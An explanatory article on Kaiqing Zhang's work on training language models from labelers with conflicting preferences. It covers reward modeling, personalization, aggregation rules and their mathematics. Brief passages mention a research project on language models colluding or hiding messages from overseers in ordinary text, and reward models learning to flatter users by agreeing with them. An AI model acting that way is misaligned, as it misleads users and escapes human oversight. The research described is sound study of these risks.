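# Kaiqing Zhang on training AI models from conflicting human preferences

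## Kaiqing Zhang and the problem of training one model on people who disagree

Kaiqing Zhang is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland, College Park. He works mainly on multi-agent learning, which studies what happens when several decision-makers learn at the same time and each one's choices change the situation the others face. Most of his papers deal with games, robots and control systems. In 2024 he co-wrote *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* with Chanwoo Park, Mingyang Liu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, all of MIT. The paper applies tools from multi-agent learning to the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots.

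In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers judge a model's answers. Developers use these judgements to predict which answers people will like, then train the model to produce more of them. Standard RLHF reduces the judgements to a single scale of better and worse. This does little harm if labelers differ only through haste or error, but more if they have heterogeneous preferences, meaning lasting differences in what they want. For example, one reader likes a blunt two-line reply and another likes a careful page, and each would make the same choice if asked again.

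### From games to human feedback

Zhang studied automation at Tsinghua University in Beijing, with economics as a second degree. He completed his doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2021 with a thesis on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) for systems with many agents. He had played Go as a child, and the success of the Go program AlphaGo inspired his choice of topic, according to the University of Maryland's *Reinforcement Learning Is All a Game for Kaiqing Zhang* (2023). His curriculum vitae lists the control and game theorist Tamer Başar as his adviser, and Ozdaglar, later his co-author on the RLHF paper, as one of his three hosts during a postdoctoral stay at MIT from May 2021 to October 2022. He spent the spring of 2022 at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, in a programme on learning and games, and joined the Maryland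 department that year. The American Automatic Control Council gave him its 2026 prize for control researchers under 35, according to the University of Maryland's *ECE Professor Kaiqing Zhang Receives Donald P. Eckman Award*.

Zhang's background is relevant to human feedback. In the 2023 profile, he explains his field through self-driving cars. Each car's goal is to arrive quickly while avoiding jams and collisions, but all the cars decide at once, and how well one does depends on what the others do. Labelers are in a similar position because each has their own preferences, but together they shape a single model. A labeler who realizes this may notice that exaggerating their preferences pulls the model further their way than reporting them honestly.

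Economists have two bodies of theory for such cases. Social choice theory studies how to merge many people's preferences into one decision, and mechanism design studies rules that give people a reason to be honest. Researchers besides Zhang also saw the connection. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer et al. (2024) argue that social choice theory is well suited to working out how developers should combine diverging input. The paper draws on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley on that subject.

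Still, human feedback is a sideline in Zhang's work. *Publications*, a list on his website, includes papers as late as 2025, nearly all on games, control and reinforcement learning, but omits the RLHF paper. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because he labels the conference papers a selection. His grant funding also suggests that his main focus is elsewhere. The National Science Foundation is paying about $540,000 over five years for a project on agents that must learn from limited, noisy or delayed information, according to the University of Maryland's *Zhang Wins NSF CAREER Award to Advance the Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2025). The examples given are cars, robots and power grids.

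A second grant does concern AI safety. The University of Maryland's *Zhang Receives Award from Open Philanthropy to Enhance Safety in Generative-AI Agents* (2025) describes a project, funded by Open Philanthropy, on whether language models that work together can come to collude or hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. Zhang says there that models in contact with each other and with humans "can develop subtle communication strategies that we might not expect". He does not discuss whose values a model should follow in that interview, so his position on that has to be inferred from his technical papers. Because he wrote those with others, they are better evidence of which problems he finds worth solving than of what he personally believes.

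### How standard RLHF works

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. They then usually train it to imitate good answers written by experts. RLHF comes next and has three steps.

The process begins with comparisons, in which a labeler sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A single scale works well for cases like this one, because hardly anyone will dispute which answer is better.

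In the second step, developers turn the comparisons into a reward model, a learned function that gives any answer a score for how much a person will probably like it. To get from "this one is better" to a number they need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

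Here σ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by modeling a single decision-maker, who perceives each answer's true reward plus a random disturbance and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and have the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. The randomness therefore represents variation in one person's judgments rather than differences in taste between people.

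Maximum likelihood fits the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. These rewards are not unique, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the differences between them. Fixing the reward of one reference answer removes the ambiguity.

The third step is fine-tuning, in which the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers. Developers normally add a penalty, with strength β (beta), for drifting too far from the starting model. With the usual measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. When β is small, the penalty is weak, and even small differences in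 reward can change the probabilities a lot.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), another standard technique, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the link between rewards and probabilities in the last formula to raise the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

### Sixty percent against forty

Suppose that, for one prompt with two possible answers, 60 percent of labelers always prefer A and the other 40 percent always prefer B. How does the Bradley–Terry model represent this disagreement?

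Call the reward gap d = r(A) − r(B). With comparisons pooled from everyone, the quantity to maximize is

0.6 ln σ(d) + 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d)).

Its slope is 0.6 − σ(d), which reaches zero when σ(d) = 0.6. Solving for the gap gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

That is a small lead. It describes a typical labeler who leans slightly towards A and would choose B four times in ten, but nobody in the example has that preference. Pooling the two groups has made their firm disagreement look like a mild preference that everyone shares. If the developers had fitted the first group alone, the gap would have grown without limit, because no finite number makes a preference certain under this formula. If they had fitted the second group alone, it would have grown without limit in the other direction.

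Collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not fix this. A group in which 60 percent of labelers always pick A and 40 percent always pick B produces the same totals as a group whose members each pick A 60 percent of the time, however many labelers take part. Developers can tell the two groups apart only if they record who gave each answer and show the same person the same pair again. A labeler with a firm preference gives the same answer both times, while a wavering labeler who does not remember the first round repeats the answer only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

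The pooled score describes the total exactly, and it ranks A above B, as a majority vote would. Models of this family have also long been used to study how travellers choose between means of transport, and a planner who wants to know how many people will take the bus doesn't need to know why each of them does. In RLHF, the score has to do more than describe the total, because it becomes the target of training.

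Fine-tuning can make things considerably worse for the minority. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the formula above makes the fine-tuned model give A 60 percent of the time, which matches the share of labelers who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or roughly 58 to 1, and A appears about 98 percent of the time. The 40 percent who preferred B then almost always get A, even though its reward is only 0.41 higher. DPO in its usual form has the same problem, since it rests on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

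Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about current methods in general in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They write that when preferences differ across a population, standard RLHF averages over the differences, which leads to inaccurate rewards and poor performance for particular subgroups. The example above is an extreme case. Real labelers both waver and disagree with one another, and a pooled dataset mixes the two in unknown proportions.

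### The 2024 paper and its two routes

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* starts from this weakness. Its first author, Chanwoo Park, was a doctoral student of Ozdaglar's at MIT, and his web page describes him as working closely with Zhang. Park submitted the first version on 30 April 2024 and a revision on 27 May, and the paper also went to a workshop at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

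Zhang and his coauthors see two challenges. One is a shortage of data. Learning a separate reward model for each labeler would address the 60/40 problem, but a single person may supply only a handful of comparisons, far too few to fit a function that must score any answer to any prompt. Pooling everyone's data provides enough comparisons but estimates the wrong thing. This is a trade-off between bias and variance. The pooled model is stable but systematically wrong for people with unusual tastes, while the individual model estimates the right preferences with large random errors. A good method has to learn from other people's data without assuming that everyone has the same preferences.

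The other challenge arises when a developer wants, or can afford, only one model for everybody. Someone must then decide how to merge conflicting preferences, and the labelers may have reason to misreport theirs. In the 60/40 example, each labeler only picks a side, so there is little room to exaggerate. Richer feedback leaves more room for it. If labelers can state how strongly they favour an answer, someone who leans mildly towards B can claim to be certain of it, and averaging the responses will then move the result further towards B.

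The first route is personalization, which means learning several reward models. Park and colleagues propose two ways to share data among labelers. One is to assume that everyone judges answers by the same underlying features and differs only in how they weigh them. The other is to group people with similar tastes. For both, they prove sample complexity guarantees, which bound how many comparisons are enough to reach a given accuracy if the assumptions hold.

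Aggregation, the second route, keeps the single model that developers already use but changes its training objective. The developer can merge the labelers' individual reward models into one, or skip rewards and merge probabilistic opinions, in which each labeler divides 100 percent among the candidate answers instead of picking a winner. For probabilistic opinions, Zhang and his coauthors add a truthful mechanism, a rule that sets outcomes and charges so that honest reporting is each labeler's best choice, whatever the others report.

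The two routes are connected, because a developer needs individual reward models before merging them. Merging reward models therefore depends on personalization having worked, and any errors left by the shortage of data carry over into the result. Merging opinions directly avoids that dependence, but it requires labelers to give percentages, which is harder than choosing between two answers.

The preprint and the ICML programme also carry different abstracts for *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback*, a small sign of how the authors wanted readers to place the work. The preprint's abstract names two principles for merging rewards, utilitarianism (roughly, maximize the total) and leximin (look first to whoever is worst off). The ICML abstract instead refers to social choice theory, the wider field that includes both.

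Park and colleagues state in an appendix that they expect the work to have no direct societal impact. That seems fair for the theorems about how many comparisons a method needs. It fits the work on aggregation less well, because the choice of rule determines how much a 40 percent minority counts. The claim depends mostly on the word "direct", since the rules don't affect that minority until a developer picks one and trains a model with it.

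## Learning a separate reward model for each person or group

Because each person provides little data, Park and colleagues split each reward model into a large part that everyone shares and a small part that belongs to one person. Everyone's comparisons then help train the shared part.

### A shared representation and personal weights

The procedure starts from a pre-trained language model, which turns a prompt and its answer into a long list of d numbers, called features. A learned function ψ condenses the features into a much shorter list of k numbers, the representation. Person i has a vector θᵢ of k weights, and their reward for an answer A is the inner product of the two short lists:

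rᵢ(A) = θᵢ₁ψ₁(A) + θᵢ₂ψ₂(A) + … + θᵢₖψₖ(A).

Suppose k is 2 and the two learned numbers happen to measure brevity and detail, though in practice they come without labels. A blunt two-line reply scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, and a careful page scores 0 and 2. A reader with weights of 1 on brevity and 0.25 on detail gives the blunt reply a reward of 2 and the careful page 0.5, so under the Bradley–Terry model this reader picks the blunt reply about 82 percent of the time. A reader with the weights reversed picks it about 18 percent of the time. Although the two readers disagree, comparisons from both help in learning what makes an answer brief or detailed.

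Maximum likelihood fits ψ and all the personal vectors together, with each comparison counted under the weights of the person who made it.

Sharing a representation can greatly reduce the number of parameters. For example, with 4,096 features and 1,000 people, separate linear models need 4,096 weights per person, or about 4.1 million in total. With a shared linear representation and k = 10, the model needs 4,096 × 10 weights for the representation and 10 more for each person, or about 51,000 in total.

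A fitted reward model is least reliable on answers unlike any that the labelers compared. If it overrates some of those answers, a language model trained to maximize the reward will tend to produce them. To guard against this, Park and colleagues consider every reward function whose reward differences on the recorded pairs are close, on average, to those of the fitted model. They then choose the policy (the language model's rule for answering) with the highest worst-case reward across these functions. They measure that reward relative to a reference policy, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant.

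To extend the method to someone who wasn't one of the original labelers, the developer freezes the representation, fits only that person's k weights to their comparisons, and repeats the worst-case step. With k = 10, this means estimating 10 numbers instead of 4,096.

### How much data each person has to supply

How much reward does a person lose by getting the trained policy instead of the one that is best for them? With N people and n comparisons from each, Park and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of the order

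C × √( kM/(Nn) + k/n ),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a small regularization term. M measures how rich the class of possible reward functions is. C is large when the recorded comparisons cover poorly the kinds of answers that the best policy would give.

The term kM/(Nn) comes from learning the shared representation, and it shrinks as the total number of comparisons from everyone grows. The term k/n comes from learning one person's weights, and only that person's comparisons reduce it. Park and colleagues also prove that on some of these problems, any method leaves a loss of order √(k/n), so halving that loss takes four times as many comparisons from the person concerned.

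When the representation is linear, the guarantee is a factor of √k above the lower bound, or about 3 when k is 10. The gap arises because each person adds k new weights, so M grows with the number of people and part of the "shared" term stays the same however many join. Whether a sharper proof could close the gap is an open question in the paper.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions, including that everyone's true reward has the shared form. The most interesting assumption is diversity, which requires the personal vectors to spread fairly evenly over all k dimensions. Formally, the k-th largest squared singular value of the matrix of personal vectors must be at least of order N/k. With 1,000 people, ten dimensions and vectors of length one, the squared components of the vectors along any direction must add up to at least roughly 100.

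Disagreement helps here because it lets the model separate brevity from detail. If all 1,000 people weighed the two in the same proportion, their comparisons would determine that combination but not each quality separately, and the shared representation might not separate the two for a newcomer who weighed them differently. Without the diversity assumption, Park and colleagues can still prove a guarantee that improves as each person supplies more comparisons. But it no longer improves as more people join, which was the reason for sharing a representation.

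The learned representation may leave out a preference that few people share. Suppose only five of the thousand people care whether an answer works when a screen reader reads it aloud. That direction has about five people's worth of weight behind it, but the assumption requires a hundred. Using one of the ten dimensions for it would improve the likelihood only slightly, so the fit would probably use that dimension for a more common preference. A newcomer with the same need could then supply thousands of comparisons without the model learning it, because the frozen representation cannot express it. This is an inference from the mathematics, and the experiments described below do not test it.

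A later paper, *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), supports this inference. It proves a bound for a related method, and the bound includes a separate penalty for each person. The penalty is the squared distance between that person's true parameters and the closest ones that the shared structure can express, so more data does not shrink it. The paper's bound on the average loss over everyone combines these penalties into a term that stays small if only a few people are badly served, so a developer who watches average accuracy could miss them. Raising k would accommodate rarer tastes, but everyone would then have to supply more comparisons.

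### Sorting people into groups

Fine-tuning a language model for each of a thousand people may be impractical, even with good reward models for all of them. Park and colleagues instead propose sorting people into K clusters and training one model per cluster.

The sorting uses no demographic information. The procedure assigns each person to whichever of K reward models makes their recorded choices most probable, and it looks for the K models with the best total fit. A practical version, built on DPO, repeatedly assigns some people to the model that currently predicts their choices best, then updates each model on the people assigned to it. In the 60/40 example, two clusters would be enough to separate the two camps.

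Choosing the number of clusters, K, is a trade-off between bias and variance. With few clusters, each model has plenty of data but lumps together people who differ, as the pooled model does with its single cluster. The error bound contains a term for the mismatch between a person's choices and their cluster's. Adding clusters shrinks that mismatch but creates more models to estimate and more ways to sort people wrongly.

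The guarantee for clusters is weaker than the one for individual models. Even if the clusters match people perfectly, the estimation error falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per person rather than the square root, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. This is partly because the proof has to cover every possible way of sorting people into clusters. Park and colleagues also dropped the worst-case step for clusters, because it would have required a set of plausible rewards for every possible sorting. They instead make the strong assumption that the data cover the answers of every policy reasonably well.

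### Five labelers and their Reddit summaries

Park and colleagues tested both procedures on summaries of Reddit posts, using a public dataset that records which labeler preferred which of two summaries. They took 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for validation from each of the five most active labelers. They built the reward models from the language models GPT-J 6B and LLaMA3 8B, and used two groups for the clustering. Each reward model's score was the share of validation pairs in which it ranked the chosen summary above the rejected one, over three runs.

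The researchers tested a linear representation, in which they froze the whole language model and trained only a final layer, and a general one, in which they froze the first 70 percent of the layers and trained the rest. The general version did better. With LLaMA3 8B, both the individual and the clustered general models beat the single pooled model, with p-values under 0.006.

The result is decent evidence that these five people differ in lasting ways and that a reward model can learn the differences. It is weaker evidence that the method solves the problem it is meant for, because each labeler supplied more than five thousand comparisons and so none was short of data. Five people are also too few to show whether the error falls as the population grows or whether people's tastes vary along ten dimensions, and the experiment did not include a newcomer.

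The experiment also omits the worst-case step because of the computation it would have needed, which Park and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The results therefore support the idea of sharing a representation, but the full procedure that the theorems cover remains untested at this scale. The experiment also scores only reward models, so it does not show whether each labeler would have preferred the summaries of a language model trained on their own reward.

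### Later methods, and what two-way comparisons cannot reveal

Liu and colleagues repeated the five-labeler set-up with a different way of sharing parameters between people. They used low-rank adaptation, a common technique for fine-tuning with less compute, which freezes a model's weights and adds a small correction formed by multiplying two thin matrices. In their method, everyone shares one matrix and each person has their own version of the other. The true rewards need not have an exact common representation, but any departure from one leads to the penalties described above.

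Their best variants reached 74.65 percent accuracy on Llama-3 8B and 66.93 percent on GPT-J 6B, compared with 73.25 and 66.13 percent for the best earlier algorithms. These gains are small. On Llama-3 the difference is about 87 of the 6,190 validation comparisons, and a different variant performed best on each language model.

A more basic limit is that a single two-way comparison from each person isn't enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, even with infinitely many people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In their counterexample, half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, so every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared either way.

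Offering a third answer makes it possible to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the population gives three answers the rewards 1, 0 and −1, and the other half gives them −1, 0 and 1. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, the answers get about 38, 24 and 38 percent of first choices. An indifferent population would give each a third, so the middle answer's lower share reveals the disagreement. Chidambaram and colleagues use a result from econometrics to show that one choice among three per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, provided the reward model is linear and the answers are sufficiently varied.

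This doesn't refute the methods of Park and colleagues, who know which labeler made which comparison and have thousands from each. Many varied two-way comparisons from the same person identify that person's preferences. But the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of parameters, which could be enormous for a realistic reward model. A shared representation with a small k would considerably reduce the number needed, provided it captures what the person cares about.

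In practice, the third option has helped only modestly so far. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each person made one choice. Offering three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposite types from 51.5 and 55.0 percent to 58.4 percent for both, but slightly lowered it for the remaining type. Models trained with the types known in advance scored between 71 and 77 percent.

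As the 60/40 example showed, anonymous totals cannot even separate lasting disagreement from wavering. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves this in general and proposes two changes to be used together: asking people the same question more than once and letting them abstain. Both are easy changes to how developers collect feedback.

Newer methods are designed for people who supply little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a reward model trained to adapt quickly to someone new. The researchers tested it on 1,287 people with about six conversations each and on 40 Reddit labelers, holding out half the users as newcomers. Each Reddit newcomer supplied only 50 comparisons. These conditions are much closer to the data shortage that motivated Park and colleagues. The reward model in *P-GenRM* (2026) infers a description of the user and criteria for judging answers, instead of treating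 the description as fixed. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and keeps training the reward model while it is in use. Its three benchmarks use people whose preferences the researchers constructed or simulated, so good scores on them are weaker evidence about real people.

Gemini 3 Flash was the best frontier model tried on *Personalized RewardBench*, a test published in April 2026, but its accuracy stayed below 76 percent in every domain. Newer models may have passed that mark since. Size alone didn't help much. One reward model with 7 billion parameters beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family on all three reported scores.

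### Flattery and shared outcomes

Personalization is open to objection even when it predicts everyone's choices well. If a person prefers answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their comparisons will give agreement a high score. Pooling comparisons across people offers some protection, because the preferences of people with opposing opinions partly cancel out and those who dislike flattery lower its score.

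A pooled reward model protects against sycophancy less than it seems to, because users often reveal their opinions in the prompt and the model can learn that agreeing with those opinions tends to please users. Personalization would then worsen a problem that standard RLHF already has.

A better reply is to limit what can be personalized. *P-GenRM* lists style, fluency, factuality, safety and values among the criteria in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. A developer could let each person set the weight on style while keeping the weights on factuality and safety the same for everyone. In Park and colleagues' model, this would mean fixing some entries of every personal vector. The developer would have to build those dimensions deliberately, since the learned ones have no labels. Values are harder to handle, because people can reasonably want a model to respect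 their values without wanting it to tell them they are right.

The other objection is that some outcomes are shared. If everyone on a forum reads the same page, a model that decides which posts to remove can't remove a post for some members and keep it for others. Personal reward models would represent each member's preferences in detail but wouldn't settle whether the post should stay. Defenders of personalization can fairly answer that much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a summary for their own use, affects nobody else and needs no compromise.

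For the remaining cases, Park and colleagues propose aggregation, and they expect that a government agency might one day require a single model. Data on individuals would still be useful then. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that developers cannot learn the ranking of answers by average reward across a population without information about who gave each judgement.

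## Combining conflicting preferences into a single model

A developer who trains one model for everyone has to merge people's preferences, and standard RLHF does this without an explicit rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify the implicit rule. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is named after a voting method. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random labeler prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset.

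The ranking can therefore change with the available alternatives, even if nobody's preferences do. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Procaccia and their coauthors checked this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model too simple to score every answer independently may even rank an answer below one that every labeler likes less.

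### The aggregation rule and alpha

Park and colleagues propose choosing the rule openly. They first fit a reward model for each person. If N people give an answer the rewards r₁, …, r_N, its aggregate reward is

(1/α) × ln( (exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N ),

and a single language model learns to maximize it. The number α (alpha) sets how much weight goes to the worst-off or best-off person. At α = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the plain average of the rewards takes its place. As α goes to minus infinity, the aggregate approaches the lowest of the rewards, and as α goes to plus infinity, it approaches the highest.

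Suppose three people give answer X rewards of 2, 2 and −1, and all three give answer Y 0.5. At α = 0, X wins by 1 to 0.5. At α = −1, the third person's −1 pulls X down to about 0.004, so Y wins with 0.5. Y overtakes X when α falls below about −0.46.

Collecting more comparisons would not settle which side of −0.46 the developer should choose. The choice depends on how much the gain to two people should count against the loss to the third, which is an ethical question.

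### What the six axioms allow

In support of this family of rules, Park and colleagues list six axioms from social choice theory:

- Monotonicity: raising one person's reward and lowering nobody's is an improvement.
- Symmetry: it doesn't matter who gets which reward.
- Continuity: small changes in rewards never make the result jump.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: someone who gives two answers the same reward has no influence on which of them ranks higher.
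- Translation independence: adding a constant to the rewards leaves the ranking alone.
- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: shifting reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them narrows, is an improvement.

They state that only their family of rules, up to transformations that keep the ranking, meets all six, but only part of the family does. At α = 1, rewards of (0, 2) aggregate to about 1.43 and rewards of (1, 1) aggregate to 1, so the unequal pair ranks higher. Every positive α violates the transfer principle in this way. The plain average ranks the two pairs equally, so it satisfies only a weak version of the principle.

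The minimum violates monotonicity because raising the reward of anyone except the worst-off person doesn't change it. Leximin fixes this by comparing the next worst-off person whenever there is a tie, but it violates continuity. Only finite negative values of α satisfy all six axioms in their strict form, and the axioms don't determine whether to use −0.1 or −10.

The family satisfies translation independence if everyone's rewards rise by the same constant. The version in the paper's appendix allows a different constant for each person, and the plain average is the only member of the family that satisfies it.

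### Comparing one person's rewards with another's

Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, and using different constants for different people can change which answer wins. Adding 3 to both of the third person's rewards in the example leaves their preference for Y at 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choices. But X now has rewards of 2, 2 and 2, and Y has 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, so X wins by 2 to about 0.88 at α = −1. The rule no longer protects the third person because they now look well off with either answer.

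An obvious remedy is to give some reference answer a reward of zero for everyone, but the winner then depends on which answer is the reference. At α = −1, X scores about −0.50 if Y is the reference, so Y wins. If X is the reference, Y scores about −1.12, so X wins.

The formula for personal rewards doesn't settle each person's reward level either. It is a weighted sum of features with no free constant, but the features have no natural zero. Measuring brevity from a different starting point adds a constant that depends on each person's weight on brevity, without changing any comparison.

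This also undermines Park and colleagues' guarantee for merged rewards, which has much the same form as their guarantee for individual models. Their proof assumes that small errors in reward differences cause only small errors in the differences between exponentials of rewards. That is false for every α except 0. Rewards of 1 and 0 differ by as much as rewards of 2 and 1, but at α = 1 their exponentials differ by 1.7 and 4.7 respectively. As written, the proof therefore covers only α = 0, the plain average. Extending it to other values would require a further assumption that fixes the level of each person's rewards.

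Economists call this the problem of comparing utilities between people. Choices reveal what each person prefers, but not whether one person is better off than another. In his impossibility theorem, Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting procedure can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but the result depends on ruling out such comparisons. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues credit d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) with showing that a utilitarian rule becomes possible once some comparison is allowed.

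The average requires less than the other rules, only that a gain of one unit mean the same for everyone. A negative α also requires knowing who is worse off to begin with. The Bradley–Terry model supplies a unit of a sort, since a reward gap of 1 means the same choice probabilities for everyone. But this gives larger gaps to people who choose more consistently, and someone can be quite sure which of two fonts they prefer while hardly caring which one they get.

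### Merging percentages instead of rewards

Park and colleagues also merge probabilistic opinions directly, without rewards. If Pᵢ(A) is the share of the 100 percent that person i gives to answer A, the pooled share of A is proportional to

(P₁(A)^α + … + P_N(A)^α)^(1/α),

with the results rescaled to add up to 100 percent. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average of the percentages. At α = 0 the geometric mean replaces the formula. Geometric pooling has the attractive property that it makes no difference whether people update their opinions on new evidence before or after the pooling. It also gives everyone a veto, because a single 0 percent brings an answer's pooled share to zero, and the same is true for negative α.

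Adding a constant to someone's rewards doesn't change their percentages, so pooling avoids the problem above. In the X/Y example, the Bradley–Terry model converts the three people's rewards into shares of about 82, 82 and 18 percent for X. At α = −1, the pooled share of X is about 61 percent, whatever constants anyone adds. Pooling is stable in this way because everyone has the same 100 percent to distribute, but this also means that a labeler who finds both answers excellent may submit the same percentages as one who finds both harmful.

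Park and colleagues present a theorem that pooling opinions and aggregating rewards are equivalent under the Plackett–Luce model if all labelers' rewards have the same lower bound. That condition is too weak when α is nonzero. Suppose one person gives two answers rewards of 0 and 0, and another gives them 2 and 0. Both people's lowest reward is 0, so the condition is met. Under the model, their probabilities of preferring the first answer are 50 and about 88 percent. Pooling these probabilities at α = 1 gives 69 percent, but aggregating the rewards first and then converting them to a probability gives 81 percent.

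The two methods agree if everyone has the same normalizing sum, the sum of exponentials used to turn a person's rewards into percentages. The proof treats these sums as equal, but here they are 2 and about 8.4. At α = 0 the sums cancel, so the methods agree even if the sums differ.

Park and colleagues adapt DPO to train on pooled opinions about questions with two candidate answers. For each question, the algorithm pools the labelers' percentages, picks one answer at random according to the pooled percentages, and treats it as the preferred answer in an ordinary DPO update. As in the 60/40 example, a weak penalty for drift then magnifies a small lead. At β = 0.1, the pooled 61 percent for X becomes about 99 percent.

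### Five values of alpha and some sample summaries

The second experiment in the paper tests reward aggregation, again on Reddit summaries. Park and colleagues used ratings of each summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, with one reward model for each quality. The three models represented three people, so the experiment didn't involve anyone's actual conflicting preferences. They merged the reward models with α set to minus infinity, −1, 0, 1 and plus infinity, and fine-tuned a language model for each value. They trained on 8,585 rated samples and kept 6,313 for testing.

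The paper reports no scores for this experiment, only the five models' summaries of the first few test posts. One post is by someone whose mother woke them with a loud television. At α = −1, the model wrote that the mother was watching the writer play video games, and at α = −∞, that the writer makes a racket while asleep. Both summaries are wrong, even though these two settings put the most weight on a summary's lowest rating and so should penalize inaccuracy most. One post is weak evidence, but the samples give no sign that α has the intended effect on a trained model.

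### The case for the average

Researchers have not agreed on what target to train a model toward when people's preferences conflict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, leaves open whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's utility, a personalized utility or a robust aggregate.

The classic argument for the average is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to justify its target. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's do too. It also assumes that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

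In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and his coauthors give a different argument for averaging rewards. They require a rule that ranks answers in the same order under every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of rewards (plus a constant) meets this requirement. This excludes the minimum and the Nash rule, which multiplies people's rewards together. They choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

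This argument is powerful if the developer has only comparisons. An egalitarian can reply that it shows that comparisons are inadequate data, and that the worst-off person still matters. The paper is compatible with that reply, since it calls the choice of rule a social and policy question and accepts that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

One of its examples shows how far apart the two sides are. Three equally common types of reader rate long, medium and short summaries. The first type gives them rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the second 0, 1 and 4, and the third 0, 1 and 0. The average favours long or short summaries, at 1.33 each against 1 for medium ones, while the Borda score puts medium first. Shirali and his coauthors call this result "mediocrity promotion". But the rule of Park and colleagues also picks medium summaries at α = −1, with a score of 1 against about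 0.40 for long or short ones, and an egalitarian would call this a fair compromise that leaves nobody with a reward of zero.

### Recovering strength of preference from response times

Echenique and colleagues prove that response times make it possible to recover the average reward, which anonymous comparisons alone don't reveal. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for the two options builds up as a random walk until it reaches a boundary at +b or −b. The walk drifts towards the preferred option at a speed v equal to the difference in utility, so strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. Ignoring the times gives the Bradley–Terry model again, with the preferred option chosen with probability σ(2bv).

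Their method multiplies each choice, recorded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on how long it took. The average of these products converges to the population's average utility difference, even if each person makes only one choice and the boundary b is unknown.

They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The estimate pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the individually fitted preferences, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Ignoring response times gave 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little room for improvement. Judging two long chatbot answers is also a different task, because people spend much of the time reading. Standard feedback datasets don't record response times yet.

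The method compares people by assuming that they all have the same boundary, so a naturally cautious labeler would look lukewarm. It also recovers differences in utility rather than levels. Differences are enough for the plain average, but a rule with negative α would still depend on arbitrary constants.

### The case for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start from the egalitarian principle that society should maximize the utility of its worst-off member. They prove that a model trained on a single reward must fall short of what would be best for a group, by at least an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. Their alternative sorts people into groups and fits a reward model for each. It then repeatedly finds the group that the current language model serves worst and updates the model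 to serve that group better.

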